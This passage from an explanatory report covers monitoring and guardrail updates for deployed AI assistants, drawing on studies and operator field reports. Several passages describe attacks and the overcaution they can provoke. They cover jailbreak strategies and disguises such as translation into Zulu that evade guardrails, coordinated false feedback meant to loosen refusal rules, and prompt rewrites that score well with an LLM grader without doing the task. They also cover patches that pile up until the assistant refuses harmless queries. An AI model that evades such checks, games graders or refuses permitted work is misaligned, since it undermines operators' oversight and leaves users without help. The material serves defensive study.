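A draft policy has to pass three sets of tests: clear-cut cases, attacks and borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. Staff keep the examples that prompted the change out of the tests, and keep related conversations and near duplicates together, so that reworded examples can't make the draft look better than it is. A person has to approve every release. The draft then runs in shadow mode and on a limited share of traffic before it replaces the old policy.

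#### Why disagreement is not an error rate

In shadow mode, the easiest number to measure is how often the new policy's decisions differ from the active policy's. Pal and colleagues warn against treating this as an error rate, because the active policy can be wrong too, and both can make the same mistake.

Suppose the two policies make different decisions on 120 of 10,000 queries. The new policy blocks 100 that the active one allows, and allows 20 that the active one blocks. Reviewers read all 120 and find that the new policy is right on 85 and wrong on 35. They also read 500 of the 9,880 queries on which the policies agree, and find that both are wrong on ten. This suggests that both policies are wrong on about 198 of the 9,880.

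| | Active policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the policies disagree | 85 | 35 |
| Estimated errors where they agree | 198 | 198 |
| Estimated error rate | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The two policies disagree on 1.2% of queries, but this rate is neither policy's error rate and doesn't show which policy is better. Most of the errors are in queries on which the policies agree, and these will include any new query type that neither policy mentions.

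Uber uses a stronger model to find such cases. The model checks each sampled interaction against the assistant's permitted tasks, without access to the classifier's decision. Reviewers then decide the cases where the two disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

### Experiments with guardrails that adapt

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how quickly guardrails can learn from one example each of several strategies for getting a model to break its rules. A language model produced up to 1,000 variations per strategy, and the study compared five ways of using them: writing text patterns to block, retraining a classifier, training a simpler classifier on embeddings, adding similar examples to a classifier's prompt, and adding a defensive instruction to the user's message.

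Retraining worked best, cutting the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and of variants that the guardrail hadn't seen by 93.6%. Text patterns worked well against the original strategies but much less well against variants. All five methods made the system refuse more harmless queries, though retraining did so only slightly. The harmless queries in the test came from the same collection as those used for training, so an operator with different users might see a larger increase in refusals.

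#### Detecting unfamiliar queries

A guardrail can learn from an attack only if someone or something detects it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this detection for an assistant run by the toll-road company Transurban. They trained a small classifier on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe short prompts, and had it flag inputs that looked unlike its training data. They tested it on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 harmful requests disguised with ten techniques. It flagged 95.5% of the disguised requests, with a precision of 96.8%.

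This precision depends on a test in which more than half of the prompts were attacks. The test figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%, so the detector would flag about 3,500 harmless queries among the agency's 100,000 a day. Only 200 of those 100,000 queries are risky, so only about 5% of the flags would be right. An operator that let every flag change the guardrail would train it mostly on harmless queries.

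When the flags were correct, the classifier needed a median of two updates, each with one example, to reach its best performance against a new technique, compared with four for the larger LlamaGuard models. Its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, changing by at most 0.4 points, while the best LlamaGuard model scored 80%. The updates changed only a small set of added weights. When Yang and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, F1 on ordinary prompts fell to 80%.

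Every unfamiliar prompt in these updates was harmful, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to unusual but harmless prompts. One of the ten techniques was to translate a request into Zulu. A guardrail trained on Zulu only in attacks may learn to block the language, and a benefits assistant that uses it could refuse residents for writing in Zulu.

Harmful requests in ordinary language cause the opposite problem. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on two new categories of misinformation, its detector didn't flag the requests because their wording looked normal, so the guardrail never adapted. The guardrail's F1 was 19% on one category and 70% on the other. The city's immigration questions are also in ordinary language, and their risk depends on what residents are asking.

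#### Six updates at Sangfor

Sangfor's system starts with at least 30 examples that staff have confirmed, which language models expand into about 4,000, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless examples are also about that subject, so the guardrail can't pass by blocking every mention of it. The system keeps all the examples that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new guardrail from scratch on everything it has kept since the first update. It releases the new version if F1 on the new type is at least 95% and hasn't fallen by more than five points on any earlier type.

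Ming and colleagues followed six such updates between April and June 2026. Each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Over the same period, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and people took over.

Gambling and role-play were two of the new types of query. At first, the guardrail let through most harmful requests about gambling and blocked most harmless requests that involved role-play.

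| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling, original guardrail | 43% | 18% |
| Gambling, after its update | 99% | 1.5% |
| Role-play, original guardrail | 97% | 67% |
| Role-play, after its update | 98% | 1.7% |

The average F1 on six general safety tests rose from 85.3% to 86.8% over the six updates. On one test, F1 fell from 77.8% to 73.8% after the gambling update and later recovered to 76.8%. Sangfor built the tests for the new types of query from its own customers' traffic, so other operators may see smaller gains.

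*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes a different way to protect old cases. Developers train a separate classifier for each new threat and leave the existing ones unchanged. They update only the router, which sends each input to the right classifier, so the risk to old cases comes from changes to the router instead.

### Patches that pile up and feedback that misleads

The main objection to frequent updates is that they gradually make an assistant refuse too much. Patches tend to follow harmful queries that the guardrails missed, because these cause incidents, whereas a resident who is wrongly refused often just leaves. Suppose each new rule wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless queries, too few for most tests to detect. If every rule blocks different queries, 20 rules would block 4%, or nearly 4,000 of the agency's queries a day.

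Some of the experiments support this. All five methods tested by Peng and colleagues increased refusals, and adding a list of forbidden requests to Uber's list of permitted ones raised the rate of wrong blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%. Patches can also loosen rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines rules that detect attacks on computer systems, and finds that the exceptions people add to stop false alarms accumulate and persist. In one case, exceptions for two named programs became one exception for a whole directory of programs.

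Sangfor's updates sharply reduced wrong blocks on both types in the table, so this isn't inevitable. Pairing each harmful example with harmless ones on the same subject probably helped, as did training from scratch on all the examples instead of adding successive patches. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with written rules. It turns users' reports of wrong decisions into rules for a guardrail, and periodically rebuilds the whole set from all the reports, because rules that are only ever added begin to overlap and depend on the order in which they arrived.

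Sangfor's release test compares each version only with the one before, so six updates could in principle lose up to 30 points on an old type of query without failing the test. This didn't happen, and F1 on the first new type fell only from 96.7% to 96.2% over the next five updates. Comparing every version with a fixed reference as well would be safer, as would setting a limit on wrong refusals for the guardrail as a whole. If the city's limit is 1% and its rules already block 0.9% of harmless questions, it has to narrow or remove an old rule before introducing one that adds 0.2 points. Rules about the heating grant should also have an end date, since the grant ends in spring.

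#### Malicious feedback

Dishonest users can mislead an operator that learns from its users. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated that malicious users can attack coding assistants by sending feedback. The city gets about 20 ratings a month, so ten people acting together could supply a third of the total. They might report every refusal to help hide income as a mistake, hoping the city will loosen the rule.

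Kim and colleagues reduce the influence of bad reports by requiring evidence before a broad rule takes effect. For each rule, the system counts the reports that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, the low end of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). If the low end is the 5th percentile and nothing contradicts the rule, the estimate is

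0.05^(1/(s + 1))

which is 22% after one supporting report and 76% after ten. A simple average would give 100% in both cases. The system uses the rule only if the estimate is above a threshold, which can be different for rules that allow requests and rules that refuse them.

They tested this on three simulated streams of requests, two about privacy and one about harmful tasks, and deliberately reversed some of the reports.

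| Guardrail | F1 with correct reports | F1 with 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 82% | 82% |
| Broad rules only, from an earlier method | 94% | 86% |
| Kim and colleagues' rules, without the evidence requirement | 96% | 85% |
| Kim and colleagues' full method | 96% | 92% |

The requirement made almost no difference when the reports were correct, but it prevented most of the damage when some were wrong. However, the wrong reports were reversed at random. If ten people submit the same false report, a rule's estimate rises from 22% after the first report to 76% after the tenth, just as it would with ten honest reports.

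Uber limits how many examples from any one source can enter its samples of live traffic, which would keep one person from adding ten reports but wouldn't stop ten people with separate accounts. Reports and errors can only start an investigation, and a person has to approve any resulting policy change. Sangfor has a similar check, and Ming and colleagues say they accept its drawbacks because it makes the system hard to poison.

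Automatic updates can also go wrong without malicious users. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), software rewrites a prompt, another model grades the change, and the system restores the last working version after three failed attempts. The paper warns that repeated attempts can produce a prompt that scores well with the grader but doesn't do the task. Test cases held back from the grader would reveal some of these failures.

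The city makes few enough updates for a caseworker to check each one. If ten people complain that the assistant refused to help hide income, the caseworker can compare the conversations with the benefit rules and see that the refusals were correct.

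## Reviews and field reports: how operators combine the levels

Operators larger than the city divide monitoring among several teams and suppliers, and two reviews from 2026 describe where this causes trouble.

### What NIST's workshops found

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three online workshops. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and had 33, 26 and 157 attendees from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted passages from the papers and comments from the attendees into the six NIST categories, and into gaps, barriers and open questions. The attendees weren't a random sample of operators, so the results show which problems experts raise but not how common each one is.

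One barrier was detecting drift. To measure it, an operator needs a baseline, a threshold and correct answers to compare with. Correct answers often cost a lot to produce or arrive late, as the benefits office's decisions do. Attendees also asked how quick fixes affect drift measurement. If the city edits its system prompt every week, a rise in refusals could come from residents' new questions or from the latest edit.

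Fragmented logs were another barrier. The city's retrieval logs are on its own servers, the model provider keeps its own records, and the benefits office has the decisions. Someone has to connect the three, and privacy law or contracts may forbid it. Employees who use AI tools through personal accounts leave no records with their employer.

Attendees also worried about the burden on users. One warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Another asked how to reduce the work users must do to check whether a system is behaving as expected. The woman who asked about bus fares, for example, would have had to read the rules herself.

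The most basic open questions were who should monitor, who should fix the problems found, and who has the authority to act on them. Attendees said it was often unclear what to do about an anomaly. They also lacked trusted standards for choosing methods and tools, and some organisations had too few experts to decide what to measure.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly settles who is responsible for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. An assistant that helps decide applications would probably be high-risk, but one that only explains the rules may not be.

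The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it or has it developed and puts its own name on it, and its deployer, which uses it. The provider of a high-risk system has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. The deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A city that builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own name could have both sets of duties.

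The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as public benefits, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest, so an operator should check which date applies to its system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

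### What software does and what people do

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems. Of these, 37 came from journals and conferences, and the other 57 were mostly preprints and websites for monitoring tools. The review divides monitoring into six stages.

| Stage | What software usually does | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Suggests some baselines and thresholds | Choose what to measure and set the rules |
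| Observe | Captures requests and answers | Set up logs and traces, with some automation |
| Detect | Runs statistical tests, rule checks and LLM judges | Little |
| Notify | Sends alerts | Read dashboards |
| Analyse | Helps to search logs and traces | Work out what went wrong |
| Respond | Blocks outputs and sometimes retrains models | Handle failures that nobody planned for |

An LLM judge might flag the answer about bus fares automatically, but someone would still have to find the step that produced it. The most frequently reported problem was difficulty locating the cause of a fault (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). No source described monitoring every layer of a system, from incoming data to the effects on users.

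There is little evidence that these monitoring approaches and tools work. Of the 78 sources that present one, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use.

The type of source accounts for much of this. By Naveed and colleagues' counts, 21 of the 24 journal and conference papers that present an approach evaluated it, eight of them in live use. Only 12 of the 54 other sources did, one of them in live use. But most of the information about assistants comes from these other sources, since they make up 46 of the 50 that cover generative AI. One company, for example, claims on its website that its tool speeds up incident resolution by 20% to 30%, but reports no formal evaluation.

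### Adobe: ranking errors by their effect on users

*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) is an early field report from Adobe, which was developing an assistant for its customer-data platform. Users at ten client organisations left 76% of interactions unrated, and one person gave about 30% of all the feedback. Adobe therefore had trained annotators label masked conversations, while specialists studied a sample of the errors.

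An early version of the assistant had an error rate above 50%, but users didn't seem to notice that many errors. This led Adobe to rank errors by severity:

- **Severity 0:** the answer looks right but is wrong.
- **Severity 1:** the answer looks wrong, and the user can't get a better one.
- **Severity 2:** the answer looks wrong, but the user can fix the problem, for example by rephrasing the question.

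The bus-fare answer is a severity 0 error, the kind that ratings are least likely to reveal.

Adobe found that many severity 0 errors were answers to questions outside the assistant's scope, so it added a classifier to reject such questions. The classifier had a precision of 90%, so one in ten of the questions it rejected was in scope. The team couldn't improve the classifier quickly, so it let users override a rejection, which reduced a wrongful rejection from a severity 1 error to a severity 2 error. A city could offer the same option when its topic filter rejects a harmless question about a new grant.

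Maharaj and colleagues say the classifier removed most of the errors it was meant to catch, but the before-and-after percentages in their paper are illustrative, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### NVIDIA: tracing complaints to a component

NVIDIA's internal assistant is available to more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it each week. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, such as the one for company policies. Another model rephrases the question to improve retrieval. For every answer, the system stores the router's choice, the rephrased question, the retrieved documents and the time each step took. Staff can compare these records with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see which step caused a complaint.

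In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative. Routing errors explained 26 of the negative ratings (about 5%). In one case, the router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part of the system that handles public holidays. Rephrasing errors explained about 3%, and the remaining 91.5% had other causes, which the paper doesn't count separately. NVIDIA's repairs to routing and rephrasing therefore addressed fewer than one in ten negative ratings.

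An LLM judge used to look for routing errors flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real errors. By these counts, 77% of its flags were wrong, although the paper reports 77% as the judge's error detection rate.

NVIDIA then replaced the router with a model about a ninth of the size, trained on examples from the assistant's own use. Routing time fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds, while accuracy stayed at 96%. The accuracy figure may be unreliable because the data consisted of 729 original examples and 32 corrections. If the original examples kept the old router's choices, the old router would score about 96% almost by definition.

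A smaller model also took over rephrasing, which cut the time for that step from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5%. A model generated the test questions from only four real errors. Together, the two changes save about one second of an average response time of 12 seconds. Shukla and colleagues don't report whether employees gave fewer negative ratings afterwards.

### Airbnb: feedback from support staff

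At Airbnb, an assistant suggests replies to support staff, who decide what to send to the customer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, asked 40 staff members to give four kinds of feedback as they worked:

1. which of two suggested replies was better
2. whether they would use it, and why
3. whether the retrieved documents were relevant
4. what information was missing

The staff covered more than 5,000 cases, each covering about 11 a day. A language model and human reviewers checked whether the feedback matched what staff had written to customers. Airbnb used the results to retrain its models for retrieval, ranking and writing, and the time between updates fell from three months to weeks.

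Airbnb also trained models on labels that people produced outside live work, so the results are more informative than a simple before-and-after comparison.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the first 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top eight | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Correctness of replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

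Roughly half of the improvement also appeared with offline labels, so live feedback doesn't explain all of it. The remaining advantage of live feedback may be slightly overstated, because the test cases also came from that feedback. Staff adopted the new system's suggestions 4.5% more often than the old one's.

The problem with training on approval also appeared in one of Airbnb's experiments. When the company trained the writing model on replies that staff clearly preferred, the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on the preferred replies that staff had also adopted raised both scores, to 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citations. Whether staff were willing to send a reply to a customer was apparently a useful check on their preferences.

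Zhao and colleagues also used about 2,000 cases to test when to ask for feedback. For missing information, agreement with reviewers was 76.5% when staff gave feedback during the case and 63.9% when they gave it afterwards. For the other three kinds of feedback, the timing made almost no difference. When the city's assistant hands a resident over to a caseworker, the caseworker could therefore note any missing rule at once and leave the other questions for later. Each question typically took one to two minutes, and Zhao and colleagues warn that staff may tire of giving feedback.

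### Hospitals: use and feedback

Duke University's health system monitors Scout, an assistant that searches and summarises patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months. Of the practitioners who completed the required course, 77.9% went on to use Scout. These figures show that clinicians found a use for the assistant, but they don't measure whether its summaries were accurate.

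The most active fifth of users accounted for 59% of the tasks. Averages over tasks therefore mostly describe these people, who may know how to get good answers. An operator should also calculate error and satisfaction rates per user, and look separately at people who tried the assistant once and never returned.

A second hospital project used written feedback to improve an assistant that drafts notes from conversations with patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analyses 107 comments. Some clinicians complained that the assistant attributed statements to the wrong speaker, so the team switched to speech recognition that distinguished speakers better. Others struggled with the recording controls, so the team replaced the text buttons with icons for play, pause and stop. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to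 30% in December.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that errors became rarer. The percentages are shares of the comments, so they would also fall if clinicians reported as many errors but sent more praise. The samples were also small, and the published percentages would fit as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The number of error reports per recorded visit would be a better measure.

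*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) uses data from 4.5 months of live use to predict which answers clinicians will reject. Operators could use such predictions to decide which answers to check first. The predictions would help less with severity 0 errors, since clinicians may accept a wrong answer that looks right.

### GOV.UK Chat: accuracy rose, but satisfaction barely changed

The Government Digital Service (GDS) combines all three levels to monitor GOV.UK Chat. It tracks live performance automatically and passes possible safety or quality problems to people for review. Its data scientists also read logs and failed conversations to decide what to improve. During the pilots, the team manually reviewed more than 1,000 answers and ran surveys, usability tests and diary studies, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat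 pilots*.

GDS widened access to GOV.UK Chat slowly. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, followed by a test with a dozen users and a pilot to which GDS invited 1,000. The assistant appeared in the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, but GDS didn't publicise it until May. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) explains that this let the team watch how people used it in real conditions. Such a soft launch works much like a staged release, but people who find a new feature by themselves may not be typical users.

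Accuracy rose from 76% on an early benchmark to 90%, according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. Users' opinions changed much less. In the first pilot, 70% found the answers useful and 65% were satisfied, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. In the later survey of app users, 73% found the answers useful and 64% were satisfied. Anyone judging the assistant by satisfaction alone would have seen almost no sign of the gain in accuracy. However, the later survey was small and reached different people, so it could have missed a real change in opinion.

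Speed had a clearer effect on satisfaction. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Streaming also tested well, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails before introducing it. Response times, measured at the technical level, can thus explain user dissatisfaction, but streaming, one possible remedy, depends on changing safeguards at the behavioural level.

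### What a deployment without a comparison group can't establish

Most of these reports compare an assistant with its own earlier performance, so any improvement may have other causes, such as a better model from the provider or users learning to ask clearer questions.

The users may also have changed. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users are satisfied, and 20 of the dissatisfied ones stop using it. Satisfaction rises from 60% to 75%, although the assistant is the same. A random comparison group would lose dissatisfied users in the same way, so the operator wouldn't mistake their departure for an improvement.

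Even a well-run A/B test of a repair doesn't show that monitoring was worth its cost, because staff might have found the same fault without it. Operators wrote most of these reports about their own products, so failed projects are probably missing.

An operator can test its monitoring more directly by introducing errors on purpose, such as corrupted data or a failed retrieval step. Naveed and colleagues recommend doing this and measuring how long it takes to detect each error and find its cause. The city could remove the age condition from the medical-costs rule in a test copy of its assistant and run typical questions through it. If no alert followed, the city would learn that its monitors can't detect this kind of mistake, without having given any resident a wrong answer.

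### Monitoring shared abilities in health care

Hospitals that use one model for many tasks must also decide how to group their results. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* for monitoring each capability, such as summarising, translating or extracting data, across all the tasks that depend on it.

Their argument starts with older medical models, each trained for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on data from a particular group of patients. These models get worse as a hospital's patients change, so it makes sense to monitor each one for that decline. Nobody trained a general-purpose LLM for the hospital's tasks or patients, so this kind of decline isn't inevitable. Its failures are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way staff use it. Several tasks may also share a weakness that monitoring each task separately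 could miss.

Kellogg and colleagues give a hypothetical example with three tasks: summarising a hospital stay, writing notes from a consultation and preparing discharge instructions. The output of each task occasionally leaves something out. The hospital has to combine the results from all three tasks to see that this happens mainly with very long inputs. It can then shorten the inputs for all three.

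A hypothetical example shows why combining results across tasks helps. Suppose three tasks each produce 1,000 summaries a month, 100 of them from very long records. In each task, reviewers find omissions in 3 of the 100 long cases and 9 of the 900 others. If length made no difference, at least 3 of the 12 omissions would fall among the long cases about 11% of the time, so no single task gives a clear warning. Across all three tasks, reviewers find omissions in 9 of 300 long cases and 27 of 2,700 others. A result like that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

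Combining tasks can also hide a problem that affects only one of them. If the omission rate for discharge instructions rises from 1% to 3% because of a badly worded prompt, the rate across all three tasks rises only to about 1.7%. The method works best if tasks that use the same ability tend to fail together, but Kellogg and colleagues present no data on how often they do. They also assume that a fix for one task will often help the others, although they acknowledge that it may not.

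The proposal also depends on automated measures. LLM judges would screen most outputs and people would review the flagged ones, but each judge needs validation for each quality it scores. The list of capabilities is incomplete. Kellogg and colleagues would still individually monitor very risky uses, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician checks.

The city can use both groupings if caseworkers record the query type of each answer they grade and the ability it required, such as applying several conditions at once. If errors on questions with several conditions rise for food assistance, housing and childcare together, engineers should look first at the model and the system prompt. If they rise only for food assistance, the cause is more likely to be in the pages about that programme.
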